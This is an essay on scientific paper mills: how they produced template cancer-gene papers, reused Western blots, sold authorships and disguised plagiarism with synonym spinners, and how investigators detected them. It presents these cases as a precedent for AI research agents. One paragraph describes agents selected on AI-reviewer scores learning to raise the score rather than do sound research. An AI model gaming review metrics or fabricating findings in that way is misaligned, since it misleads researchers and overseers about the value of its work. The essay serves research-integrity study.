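# Paper mills as a precedent for research optimized for acceptance

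## What journals check and what paper mills sell

A paper mill is a business that produces research papers or sells authorship on them, and manipulates the publication process so that journals accept them. The buyers are mostly researchers, doctors and students who need publications for their careers. Publishers have known of such firms since at least 2010, according to *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023), a white paper from the publisher Hindawi. Hindawi had to retract thousands of papers after mills got into its themed issues.

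Fraud in science is much older than paper mills, but the mills help show what happens when people produce research to pass a check rather than to find something out. They have done this for well over a decade, while the checks changed in response, and they have left a large record. The same question now applies to AI, since some AI systems can write research papers and others can grade them.

### From submission to index

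An author submits a manuscript to a journal, and an editor either rejects it or sends it to reviewers, typically two or three unpaid researchers in the same field. The reviewers write comments and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal need not send a manuscript for review or follow the reviewers' advice, and it may reject a paper even after accepting it. Anyone who has the editor's cooperation can therefore get a paper accepted without the reviewers' approval.

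After a paper is published, databases such as Web of Science, run by the company Clarivate, and Scopus, run by the publisher Elsevier, list it if its journal has met their standards. Web of Science journals also receive an impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations their recent papers get in a year. A promotion committee without the expertise to judge a paper on tumor genetics can still look up whether the journal is indexed and what its impact factor is.

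### What reviewers see

Reviewers judge a manuscript's text, tables, figures and references. They seldom see the raw data (the individual measurements behind the averages), and they never see the experiment. Practice varies by field. *From policy to practice* (Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of 275 journals in ecology and evolution and found that 38.2% required authors to share data. Of those, 59.0% wanted the data in time for peer review, so reviewers could count on having it at between a fifth and a quarter of the journals. In *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, 200 of 210 editors said they would support a reviewer's request for raw data, though about one in six of them wanted a compelling reason first. Few would make acceptance depend on whether the data was provided, unless their journal already required sharing.

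*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) shows that false data is much easier to detect when a journal can see each patient's values. Carlisle examined 526 clinical trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 44% of trials when he had a spreadsheet of individual patient data (67 of 153), but in only 2% when he had just the manuscript and its summary figures (6 of 373).

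Those two groups are not directly comparable, because at first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial already looked suspicious. From 2019 the journal asked for them routinely from the countries that submitted most, which allows a fairer comparison. Among trials from mainland China, Carlisle found false data in none of the 39 read without a spreadsheet before the change, and in 22 of the 48 read with one afterwards. Carlisle concedes that what counted as false was one person's judgment, but it seems very unlikely that the trials themselves had changed that much in so short a time.

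One fabricated trial in the set was revised five times and published before anyone asked for its spreadsheet. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found copied blocks of numbers. Rejection did not always prevent publication. Of the trials with false data, 24 were eventually published, 21 of them in other journals.

*Can I trust this paper?* (2025) recounts how the journal editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 manuscripts whose results looked too good, a request most journals never make. Authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results, so only one passed. The other 40 were not necessarily all fraudulent. Miyakawa (2020), in *No raw data, no science*, allows that some authors may not have wanted to gather and upload their files, and that some of the mismatches may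 have been careless errors.

Even diligent reviewers can miss fabrication, because they assume that the authors did what the manuscript describes, and a competent fabrication gives them little reason to doubt it. Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026), in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, describe manuscripts that they handled as editors and seriously suspected were fabricated. Some of these had a clear and relevant question, consistent figures and conclusions that appeared to follow, and only small oddities raised suspicion. They also describe how awkward it is to ask honest authors, who are the great majority, to prove that their data are real. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, editors and publishers doubt that peer review can detect fraud.

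### Mills, brokers, fake journals and lone fraudsters

The usual definition of a paper mill comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body that advises journals and publishers. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2023) defines a paper mill as an individual, a group or an organization that "aims to manipulate the publication process" to get articles published "for the purposes of financial gain". The paper need not be fake. An earlier description, from a forum that COPE (2020) held, was narrower and referred to organizations that produce and sell fraudulent manuscripts. The wider wording is better because Hindawi's white paper describes mills that also solicit genuine papers from authors who will pay for faster publication, and a definition that required fabricated data would not cover this practice.

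According to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (2024), mills sell whole manuscripts to existing teams of authors, single places on the author list (before or after acceptance), editorial handling, peer review, and citations to their other products. *Fake publications in biomedical science* puts the fees at $1,000 to $25,000, depending among other things on the topic, the impact factor of the target journal and whether the client wants fake experiments included. Some mills guarantee publication. *How to fight fake papers* notes that a better place on the author list costs more. Customers are paying for an entry on their CV, and the price depends on how much that entry is worth to an employer.

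Brokers, as Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) use the word in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, connect those who produce fraudulent papers with those who publish them, and need not write anything themselves. The researchers looked for traces of such arrangements at the large journal *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. They flagged 45 editors, mostly for accepting far more papers that were later retracted or publicly criticized than chance would explain. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some of that concentration results from the method, since retractions were one of the grounds for flagging. The method less easily explains the links among the editors. Members of one cluster, spread over four countries, sent most of their own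 submissions to one another, and the journal has retracted more than half of the articles the group accepted.

Predatory journals charge authors a fee and claim to run peer review but accept nearly everything, so there is no real check to defeat. *Improper Legitimization of Hijacked Journals Through Citations*, by Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues, explains that a hijacked journal is a fake website that uses a real journal's title and registration number to collect fees. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, hosts a public list of hijacked journals that grew from about 100 entries in May 2022 to more than 400 three years later. Some authors who pay such journals are victims. Mills can use both predatory and hijacked journals, but a paper in a real, indexed journal is worth more to the buyer, and getting it there means passing or corrupting a real check. The line between predatory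 and legitimate journals is not always clear. In *Trouble at paper mill*, Watson warns against calling Hindawi predatory, but also describes its persistent emails to authors and its promises of rapid publication.

Most people associate scientific misconduct with a lone fraudster, such as Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent study linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A lone fraudster usually wants people to believe a particular claim, and a claim that attracts attention also attracts attempts to replicate it. A paper mill has no stake in its papers' conclusions. A dull result on an obscure molecule suits it well because other researchers are unlikely to check it.

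COPE warns that the signs of a mill often show only across many papers, in shared images, layouts or phrasing, so it tells editors to assess suspect papers as a batch. It also has less confidence in raw data than Carlisle does. It says that requesting files in mill cases often settles nothing, because editors cannot easily tell fabricated files from genuine ones without help from the authors' institution. The two positions are compatible, because Carlisle caught people who had copied and pasted within a spreadsheet, and a business that expects the request can prepare a more convincing spreadsheet.

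### Acceptance in place of value

People buy papers because a doctorate, a promotion or a cash bonus may depend on having one in an indexed journal, even for people whose job is not research. According to the Embassy of Good Science's *Paper Mills*, as recently as 2021 Beijing's health authority required attending physicians in non-research posts to have a minimum number of first-author papers before promotion. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices about research misconduct among medical residents* (2024) reports a survey of 6,200 trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China, where promotion depends heavily on papers and income depends heavily on promotion. In the survey, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else. But the question covered ghostwriting for a colleague as well as buying from a mill, and the survey used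 a convenience sample. The answers are also oddly uniform. Between 46.7% and 50.6% of respondents admitted to each of seven kinds of misconduct, and 53.7% admitted to at least one, so those who admitted to any admitted on average to at least six. Some may have given the same answer throughout without considering each question. Even if the true rate were a fraction of the reported one, though, the market would be large.

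Employers want to know whether someone does valuable research, but that is slow and expensive to judge, so they count the person's papers accepted by indexed journals. The count is somewhat informative as long as authors write papers mainly to report what they found. But a paper mill specializes in getting papers accepted, and it earns nothing extra if they are right, so it can raise the count without adding anything to knowledge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

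This argument applies even if no one intends to deceive. A research agent, meaning an AI system that carries out several steps of a study and writes the paper, can produce many manuscripts, and a language model can score each one as a reviewer would. If developers train or select agents on those scores, they reward whatever raises the score. Sound research is one way to raise it, but whether it is the easiest way depends on what the reviewer can see, and an AI reviewer that reads only the finished manuscript is in much the same position as a human reviewer. Paper mills have also started using AI. *AI-Generated Scientific Papers* (2026) describes firms that download public data, run a standard analysis, add an AI-written introduction and discussion, and sell the author slots.

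### What can happen after publication

The strongest remedy for a bad published paper is retraction, a public notice from the journal that readers should no longer rely on it. The paper normally stays online with the notice attached. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* describes COPE's 2025 revision of its advice. The guidelines now list the use of a paper mill as a ground for retraction. They also cover batch retractions, in which a journal withdraws hundreds of papers at once, and recommend offering a fresh review to authors who may have had no part in the fraud. COPE's 2023 guidance had advised editors to avoid the term "paper mill" in notices and to leave out the signs that gave a paper away, since mills could learn from them. That advice is sensible for security, but it means outsiders have to infer which retractions involved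 a mill.

An expression of concern is a weaker notice that a journal issues when doubts about a paper are credible but the evidence is not yet conclusive, or when an investigation will take months. Some stay in place permanently.

Much of the detection happens outside journals. On PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, most comments report possible problems, and many come before a retraction. Richardson and colleagues counted 105,325 articles with comments on the site by February 2024. Nobody is required to act on these comments, and at *PLOS ONE* the researchers counted 2,241 articles with PubPeer comments and 702 retracted articles.

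Databases can punish a whole journal by removing it from their lists, which is called deindexing. Clarivate may first put a journal on hold while it investigates. It lifted such a hold on *Heliyon* in 2026 after an internal audit that led to 687 retractions and 80 expressions of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* (2026). *Heliyon* published over 17,000 articles in 2024 and about 3,000 in 2025, though stricter screening may account for part of the drop. A journal removed from Clarivate's Web of Science also loses its impact factor, and Retraction Watch notes that submissions may then plummet.

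Delisting is a heavy penalty, and it can come after a journal has tightened its checks. By 2023, *Bioengineered* had begun asking authors for raw data and vetting reviewers more closely. In March 2025, a group of volunteer investigators concluded that this seemed to have stopped new mill papers, but that hundreds of older articles with questionable images still carried no warning. Clarivate removed the journal from Web of Science the next month, as Retraction Watch's *Web of Science delists bioengineering journal in wake of paper mill cleanup* (2025) reports. Mills and brokers can also move to another journal when one is delisted. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow one firm, the Academic Research and Development Association, which advertised a list of journals where it could guarantee publication. The list kept changing, and they conclude that such organizations can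 evade deindexing.

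## 2010 to 2020: made-to-order biology papers and the sale of authorship

In 2013 the journalist Mara Hvistendahl reported in *Science* that companies in China were selling finished manuscripts and places on author lists. Investigators took several more years to identify such papers in large numbers, and many turned out to be about human genes in cancer. Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, found 204 cancer papers whose retraction notices mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article. Of these, 167 named a human gene in the title. That share is probably inflated because investigators had been looking hardest at gene papers, but the subject also suited paper mills unusually well.

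### Filling in the template

A mill first needed a topic that nobody had covered. Humans have about 40,000 genes, including those that do not code for proteins, and a researcher can plausibly study nearly any of them in nearly any cancer. Adding a microRNA, a short RNA molecule that helps control how active genes are, multiplies the possible combinations. Mills probably also favored fashionable topics. Van der Heyden (2021, *The 1-h fraud detection challenge*) reports from experience that suspicious figures become more common in exciting, widely read fields, such as microRNA research at one time.

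The mill could then reuse the topic. *Image Integrity in Research Publication* (Christopher, 2020) includes a diagram of this "theme and variations" approach, in which a little-studied gene is the theme and each manuscript puts it in a different cancer. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* (Park, West and colleagues, 2022) reports a search that found 174 papers on reducing the activity of one of 17 genes in cancer cells, with a median of eight papers per gene. One gene, *NOB1*, had 15 papers on cancers from the brain to the thyroid. The list shows how the template could work, but it does not prove that a mill wrote every paper on it, because honest laboratories also study one gene in several cancers and the researchers had picked most of the 17 genes because they appeared in earlier suspicious papers. The genes mills used were not always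 obscure, since a gene with some existing literature gives the writer something to cite. Across all the papers in which Park and colleagues found errors, the main gene had a median of 167 publications, compared with 31 for randomly chosen genes.

According to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, mills then probably wrote the text from templates of ready-made sentences, changing only the technical terms. The results were easy to invent because single-gene experiments produce small sets of numbers and a few images, which anyone with basic image software can alter. By contrast, Byrne and colleagues say that faking the data for a whole-genome study may take about as much work as collecting it.

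A typical paper also needed Western blots, which are laboratory images in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. Mills could reuse blots and other pictures under new labels. The pseudonymous investigator Smut Clyde (2020) found photographs of the same tumors, sometimes flipped or rotated, in several papers that presented them as bone, esophageal and liver cancer.

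Finally, the mill sold the author positions and submitted the manuscript. A genuine study of this kind can take years because researchers need funding and ethical approval, and then have to run and repeat the experiments. A mill can skip nearly all of that, so Byrne and colleagues think peer review is its slowest step. That would explain why mills send the same manuscript to several journals at once and sometimes supply journals with invented reviewers.

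### One paper, part by part

A 2019 paper whose title begins *Ailanthone exerts anticancer effect by up-regulating miR-148a expression* claimed that the compound inhibited proliferation, migration and invasion in a breast cancer cell line. An Elsevier journal later retracted it. The retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, quotes Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist and research integrity consultant, on the strange Western blots that this paper shared with more than 400 others.

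Nearly every part of that title matches something an editor or reviewer would look for. Breast cancer makes the paper medically relevant and suitable for many journals. Ailanthone, a plant compound, makes it look like a possible step toward a drug. The microRNA supplies a mechanism, which reviewers usually want, and pairing it with the compound makes the work new. The cell line, MDA-MB-231, is standard and kept by many laboratories, so the experiments sound feasible. Growth, movement and invasion are the usual things to measure in cancer cells, so a reviewer may expect to see all three. The blots appear to confirm that the proteins changed as the text describes.

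If the experiments had taken place, a reader would have learned that one compound slowed one line of cells in a dish, which is a modest but legitimate result. The claim in the title could still be true, but without reliable images the reader learns nothing about ailanthone, including whether it works.

### Why reviewers accepted them and few people repeated them

In a table, Byrne and colleagues sort the warning signs by who is in a position to notice them. They assign reviewers the wrong controls, data that look too neat, and poor reasons for studying a gene, such as that nobody has yet looked at it in a particular cancer. They leave duplicated images to journal staff. A weak rationale is also common in honest papers, so a reviewer who rejected every manuscript with one would reject a lot of real work.

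When a librarian asked Bik why peer review had not caught the 400 papers, Bik said the similarities are hard to see when handling a single paper. Bik was less forgiving when peer review missed backgrounds that repeated within one paper, which a person can find in seconds. Jana Christopher, who checks images for FEBS Press, reports in *The raw truth about paper mills* that such manuscripts tend to get through peer review smoothly.

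Replication offered little protection. Repeating a gene experiment takes months of work and expensive materials, and journals prefer positive results, so a laboratory that fails to reproduce a finding will probably never publish the failure. Byrne and colleagues expect that students and junior researchers are the most likely to try, and that they may blame a failure on their own mistakes. Failed repeats sometimes come to light. A 2018 paper in *RSC Advances* reported that a gene called *PCDH8* caused thyroid cancer cells to die. In the retraction notice, Fisher (2021) describes duplicated bands in the paper's blots and says that the authors repeated the test, found no effect on cell death, and asked for the retraction.

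### Matching the backgrounds of Western blots

The Wire explains that no two real blots should look alike, because each has its own specks, smears and uneven shading. Before 2018, people who checked blots mostly looked for repetition within a single paper. In the largest such effort, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik and coauthors examined 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot" and found inappropriate duplications in 782 of them, or 3.8%. Ten years later, journals had retracted 177 of the 782, as Bik told Retraction Watch in *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world*. Carelessness or one person's cheating can explain a duplicate within a single paper, but not why strangers at different hospitals would publish blots with the same background.

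FEBS Press had been checking images before publication since 2015. According to Christopher, about 27% of its manuscripts had image problems that the authors could correct, and 2.1% had problems serious enough to stop publication. Christopher at first found mainly honest errors and, very rarely, individual misconduct, but in early 2018 began to see manuscripts that seemed to follow a common template.

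Christopher's 2018 report in *FEBS Letters* described 12 manuscripts that different research groups had submitted to the publisher's journals. The blots had unusually regular bands, none of the usual stains, and identical backgrounds, apparently because someone had pasted the bands onto the same empty background. The publisher rejected all 12, according to *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis*.

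This method compares a new manuscript with others the same analyst has seen, so it can miss a mill that sends each publisher only one paper or uses a different background each time. *FEBS Open Bio*, one of the publisher's own journals, later retracted several mill papers that had passed its checks. According to *Serving the scientific community*, new software that looks for duplicates across papers had exposed them. Asking authors for the original images did not always settle a case. In one reply shown in Christopher's slides, the author wrote that the three main researchers had died in a plane crash the previous week and that the computers holding the data had been destroyed with them.

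Bik and three other investigators, who used pseudonyms or first names, made the same comparison across published papers in February 2020. A PubPeer user had noticed that the blot backgrounds matched between panels, and the group found that they also matched between papers. The group had linked more than 400 papers, most of them published between 2018 and 2020, by the time Bik published *The Tadpole Paper Mill* (2020), named for the shape of the bands, on the blog Science Integrity Digest. That same week, Byrne and Christopher published a paper on 17 manuscripts from the same set, which they had found separately. Two teams would be unlikely to find the same set separately if the resemblance were imaginary.

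Jining No. 1 People's Hospital accounted for 101 of the papers. They had few authors in common, and those authors came from departments as different as pediatrics and vascular surgery. It seems very unlikely that they all independently obtained tadpole-shaped bands on the same background.

Bik's group also used similar titles and bar charts as markers, but these are much weaker evidence. Readers noted on the blog that the charts looked like the default output of a popular graphing program, and that authors who shared a translator might end up with similar titles. Bik had already written that neither feature was a problem by itself. When another reader asked about a paper with the right kind of title but no tadpole blot, Bik replied that these features were not enough to make it suspicious. This was a sensible way to avoid false positives, but the method therefore misses mill papers without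 blots and those from mills that vary their work more. Smut Clyde described a set of these more varied papers later that year, with image manipulations that seemed tailored to individual customers.

An identical background shows that someone fabricated an image, but not who. Richardson (2026) found the same background pattern in blots that at least six antibody suppliers used to advertise their products, and in thousands of other product listings. A shared background is therefore better evidence of a mill when the papers also share a template and their authors have no other connection. By March 2021, the investigators' lists had grown to more than 1,300 papers suspected of coming from mills, and journals had retracted 370. Richardson and colleagues later linked 2,213 papers through shared images.

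### Checking the gene sequences

Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney, and Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found a marker that does not depend on images. In a gene knockdown experiment, researchers lower the activity of a gene by adding a short piece of RNA that matches it. They treat other cells with a control sequence that should match no human gene, and compare the two. Papers print these sequences as strings of letters. No reviewer can interpret them by eye, but anyone can look them up in a public database of known genes.

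In 2017 Byrne and Labbé reported 48 strikingly similar knockdown papers on human cancer cells, published in 25 journals. They looked up the papers' sequences by hand and found that 38 papers had at least one that did not match its description. In 37 of these, the supposedly inactive control matched a human gene. Some of the results were impossible, because the same sequence changed the cells when authors described it as active and left them unchanged when they described it as a control. Journals later retracted 14 of the 48 papers. According to Byrne and colleagues, one retraction notice disclosed that the authors had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company.

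Labbé, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-automated fact-checking of nucleotide sequence reagents in biomedical research publications*, turned the method into a program called Seek & Blastn. It works in three steps:

1. It extracts each sequence from a paper, along with the authors' description of it as targeting a gene or as an inactive control.
2. It looks the sequence up with Blastn, a standard search tool for genetic databases.
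3. It flags the sequence if the search result contradicts the description.

The program flagged all 38 faulty papers, and only one other, among the 48 that its developers had used to refine it. In a fairer test on 155 more varied papers, it flagged 31 correctly and 40 wrongly, and missed eight that had errors. Some of the false positives came from legitimate sequences from other species, and many from the program misreading the text, so a person has to verify every flag.

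Park and colleagues ran the program on more than 11,700 papers, which produced 3,423 flags to check by hand, and confirmed wrong sequences in 712 papers from 78 journals. In *Oncology Reports*, between 8.3% and 12.6% of each year's original papers from 2014 to 2018 contained at least one wrong sequence. In *Gene*, the share never exceeded 4.2%. Journals had retracted only 11 of the 712 papers, and most of the retraction notices did not mention the wrong sequences.

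A wrong sequence is weaker evidence of a mill than a shared blot background, because honest researchers also mislabel sequences. About a fifth of the wrong primers (short pieces of DNA used to copy and measure a gene) matched the equivalent gene in another species, usually a rat or a mouse. Byrne and colleagues consider this error implausible in a genuine study of human genes, but a laboratory that works with both mice and human cells could conceivably mix up its primer lists.

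Repeated errors are stronger evidence. Park and colleagues found errors in 75 knockdown papers, 31 of which used the same faulty control or a close variant. In the 2019 test, all ten papers with a faulty control closely resembled the original 48 in wording, compared with 12 of 28 papers with other wrong sequences. Writers who did not understand the experiment would produce this pattern if they copied the control along with the rest of the template. But honest scientists also borrow controls from published papers, so even a repeated error needs supporting evidence from the text.

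The method cannot check papers that print no sequences, and it will pass a fabricated study whose sequences are correct. The program also cannot automatically flag a sequence that matches a different human gene from the one named in the paper, so a person has to look for these mismatches. Seek & Blastn is free, so a mill can run it on a manuscript before submitting it.

### Authorship for sale in Moscow

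These investigations concentrated on biology and mostly on Chinese hospitals, but a company in Moscow sold authorship in many other subjects. In 2012, Russia's government set a target of raising the country's share of papers in Web of Science to 2.44% by 2015. Universities then wrote publication targets into contracts and tied promotions and bonuses to them. International Publisher LLC, a registered company with an office in a Moscow skyscraper, met some of the resulting demand through a website, 123mi.ru. Customers could choose a topic, a position in the author list and a rough standard of journal, but they learned the journal's name only after paying.

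In July 2019 the company claimed to have placed more than 10,000 researchers on more than 2,000 papers, but Retraction Watch could not verify the numbers (*Russian site says it has brokered authorships for more than 10,000 researchers*, 2019). Clarivate counted 344 papers for sale, 303 of them supposed to appear in journals indexed by Scopus and 32 in journals indexed by Web of Science. First authorship started at 32,200 rubles, or about $500, and fourth place cost around $380. Clarivate sent a cease-and-desist letter, but by December 2020 the company was advertising 633 papers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Unethical Practices in Research and Publishing* (2021).

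Some buyers made a profit. T-invariant's *The Second Iran-Iraq War* (2025) mentions a lecturer from Tula who paid 77,900 rubles for a publication and later won a grant of 200,000 rubles.

To check whether the company delivered what it advertised, a correspondent for the Russian outlet The Insider bought a place on a paper about teaching entrepreneurship, and a journal published it. The paper reported a survey of students in Omsk, but none of its authors lived or worked in the region or specialized in education. They included journalists, a historian and a chemist, and some confirmed that they had paid.

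Abalkina (2021), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, tried to find the rest by collecting 1,009 of the company's offers and searching for each title by hand. Prices ranged from 180 to 5,000 euros. The company offered places on roughly 2,000 papers over nearly three years. Abalkina put the total asking price for all the places at $6.5 million, but the company may not have sold every one.

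To confirm a match, Abalkina compared the published paper with the advertisement by title, year, number of authors and the country or region of the journal. In one disguised example, the advertisement offered four places on a paper about supply chains in higher education, to appear in a European journal in 2020. Abalkina found two papers from 2020 with nearly the same title. Abalkina accepted the one published in Germany, which had four authors, and rejected the one published in Venezuela, which had seven.

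The search found 434 papers, corresponding to 419 of the offers. Of these papers, 44% matched on all four points, 41% on three and 15% on two. Many of the weaker matches also had a similar abstract or an author from the advertised country. A few matches may still be wrong, especially where the topic was common, so Abalkina describes the papers as potentially linked to the mill. Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021) had separately identified nearly 200 published papers that the company may have brokered.

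Abalkina suspected that most of the unmatched offers had also become papers. Some were probably published under new titles, but others may never have found a buyer or a journal. The search also misses papers the company sold privately, and many contracts signed by its foreign offices never appeared on the site.

Abalkina found from the offers that the company usually had a manuscript written only after selling some of the places, so the buyers could be on the author list from the start. Nandita Quaderi, the editor in chief of Web of Science, had suggested in 2019 that authors sold extra places after a paper was accepted and then asked the journal to add the names, which a journal could catch by questioning late changes to the author list. The manuscript writers often worked in Ukraine and took material from Russian-language dissertations, according to Times Higher Education's *Academic fraud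 factories are booming, warns plagiarism sleuth*. Translating the material into English hid the copying from text-matching software, as paraphrasing tools later did for sources already in English.

The company also changed where it published. At first it relied on a few predatory and low-quality journals, but Scopus removed some of them from its index. Abalkina also found 22 of the papers in hijacked journals, which were no safer. The company appears to have placed new versions of at least 15 of these in real journals, probably because it had promised its customers an indexed publication. From late 2020 it turned increasingly to established publishers. Some editors seem to have cooperated, since a few advertisements reserved one author position for an editor of the journal. But editors at most of the real journals probably didn't know about the scheme, since 98 of the 152 that Abalkina identified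 had published only one of the papers.

COPE's advice to assess suspect papers as a batch was of little use to those 98 journals, because none of them had a batch. An editor might have wondered why an economist and a medical researcher had written about chemical engineering together, but unusual collaborations are legitimate and sometimes valuable. Abalkina concluded that each paper could look entirely legitimate until one examined the whole sample. Unlike the tadpole papers, which shared a template that anyone could see, these were written individually, and Abalkina could connect them only because the company had advertised them publicly.

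## 2021: tortured phrases and the detection of disguised text

The papers International Publisher sold were hard to connect because people had written each one separately. Text from a computer program is easier to trace because the program tends to repeat wording across its output. Investigators first used this to trace text from a program that three students had written as a prank.

### SCIgen

In 2005, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, which generates nonsensical computer science papers. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Bad translations signal misconduct in scientific articles*, they wanted to show how badly some conferences review submissions, and a world conference on cybernetics and computing accepted one of the papers. SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from parts. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated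 Text* (2010) explains that it puts random keywords into ready-made sentence structures and adds random graphics and references. The result can pass for a real paper until someone who knows the subject tries to understand it.

Other people then used SCIgen to get publications. In 2012 Labbé, who later worked on Seek & Blastn, found SCIgen papers in the published proceedings of more than 30 conferences. *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) reports that a 2013 study Labbé coauthored found a total of 85 published SCIgen papers.

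The keywords vary from paper to paper, but the wording around them comes from a limited stock. Problematic Paper Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* includes two typical examples, "operator error alone cannot account for these results" and a mention of a "Motorola bag telephone". Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, searched the full text of published papers for such passages. According to *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), they found 262 papers from SCIgen and similar programs, and publishers had not retracted 197 of them.

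These papers were rare even in computing. Cabanac and Labbé estimated that SCIgen accounted for 75 papers per million in the field, a figure cited in *AI vs. Human* (2023). Anyone who reads a page of SCIgen's output can see that it is nonsense, so it suits only conferences and journals where nobody reads the submissions. *A Benchmark Corpus for the Detection of Automatically Generated Text* (2022) points out that the search method can detect only text from programs that use a fixed grammar.

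### From "random forest" to "arbitrary timberland"

Real text is more convincing than random text, and the easiest way to get it is to copy someone else's paper. Plain copying became risky once journals adopted text-matching software, which compares a manuscript with published documents and reports the runs of words they share. *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science* (Hautemulle, 2022) describes how copied passages were disguised with text spinners, programs that replace words with synonyms. These were easy to find. One of them, Spinbot, had been online for a decade by 2021 and would rewrite up to 10,000 characters at a time for free.

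A spinner replaces words without regard to the terms they belong to. This does limited harm to ordinary prose but ruins technical terms such as "random forest", which names a statistical method and loses that meaning when its words are replaced. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave the garbled terms their name in *Tortured phrases*. Their examples include "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "innocent Bayes" for naïve Bayes and "flag to clamor" for signal to noise. When they entered the correct terms into Spinbot, it returned the tortured versions.

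One of their cases is an article on new technology in the logistics industry, published in February 2021 in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Its section on related work seems to consist of abstracts from other papers, rewritten by software. One of the original abstracts describes sorting Turkish tweets into categories with "Support Vector Machine and Random Forests classifiers". In the logistics article this became "support vector machine and the arbitrary timberland arrangement". Similarly, "accuracy rates" became "exactness rate", and the banking sector became "the financial area". The source is easy to confirm because both versions give the same figures, 89.97% for banking and 84.02% for football. In a passage taken from a second abstract, CNN, short for convolutional neural network, became "Cable News Network".

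Software that looks for matching sequences of words would find few in these passages, but a search for "arbitrary timberland" finds the article immediately. Cabanac and colleagues found two more known tortured phrases in it, compared the passages with the original abstracts, and reported the article on PubPeer.

The check on copying had therefore created the marker. Text-matching software measures overlap in wording, which is only a proxy for copying, and a producer can reduce the overlap without writing anything new. The easiest way to do so introduced odd terms that rarely appear in honest writing. If the logistics article had copied the abstract word for word, it would have contained "random forests", like thousands of genuine papers, and a search for odd terms would have missed it. Other narrow checks may have the same effect, because people change the feature the check measures and may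 leave traces elsewhere.

This doesn't always happen, however. International Publisher's writers got past the same kind of software by translating Russian dissertations, and a competent translation contains no odd phrases. Such phrases appear only when people evade the check with a crude tool and nobody corrects the result.

### *Microprocessors and Microsystems*

Cabanac and colleagues found the first phrases by chance while reading recent papers. They read the papers that contained them, found more phrases, and searched again. In May 2021 they searched for 30 phrases in Dimensions, a database with full-text search. *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal, had more matching articles than any other publication. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, 860 articles contained at least one phrase, and 31 of them were in this journal.

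The researchers then examined 1,078 articles that the journal had published since February 2018. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in its 2018 to 2020 volumes to 25 days in its early 2021 volumes, while its output had nearly tripled in a year. Many articles also shared submission, revision and acceptance dates. In one block of 30, all three dates matched to within a day. Most of these 30 belonged to a special issue (a themed collection, often run by a guest editor) that was missing from the journal's own list of special issues.

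The researchers ran a detector on the abstracts to see whether software had written the articles. OpenAI had released the detector to recognize text from GPT-2, an early language model, and it scores each text from 0 to 1. The suspect set was 389 articles that the journal had accepted in under 30 days. The researchers used five control sets to test other explanations for a high score.

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or higher |
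|---|---|---|
| Suspect set, accepted in under 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Earlier articles from the same journal, accepted in more than 40 days | 50 | 16% |
| Articles on similar topics from respected applied mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics abstracts, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Abstracts from a Chinese journal, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
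| Elsevier articles from 2021 in all fields | 139,236 | 3% |

The Chinese abstracts are the most important control. Of the journal's articles accepted in under 30 days, 97.5% had authors in mainland China, so the obvious innocent explanation was that researchers had used a translation program. Translation did raise the scores, but only to about half the suspect set's level. Cabanac and colleagues put the margin of error at 23 percentage points for each small sample of 50 and 8 points for the suspect set, so the 45-point gap is larger than the two margins combined.

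It is less clear what the detector was picking up. It scored one badly garbled passage about robot football at only 0.015, and OpenAI had not published its false-positive rate. The researchers at first suspected that language models had produced the tortured phrases, but their test of Spinbot pointed to a much simpler tool. Cabanac later tried to get such phrases from language models and failed, according to Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*. So the scores are good evidence that the abstracts were odd, but poor evidence that GPT-2 wrote them. They matter mainly because the researchers had chosen the suspect set by its dates, without looking at the wording, and the wording turned out to be unusual too.

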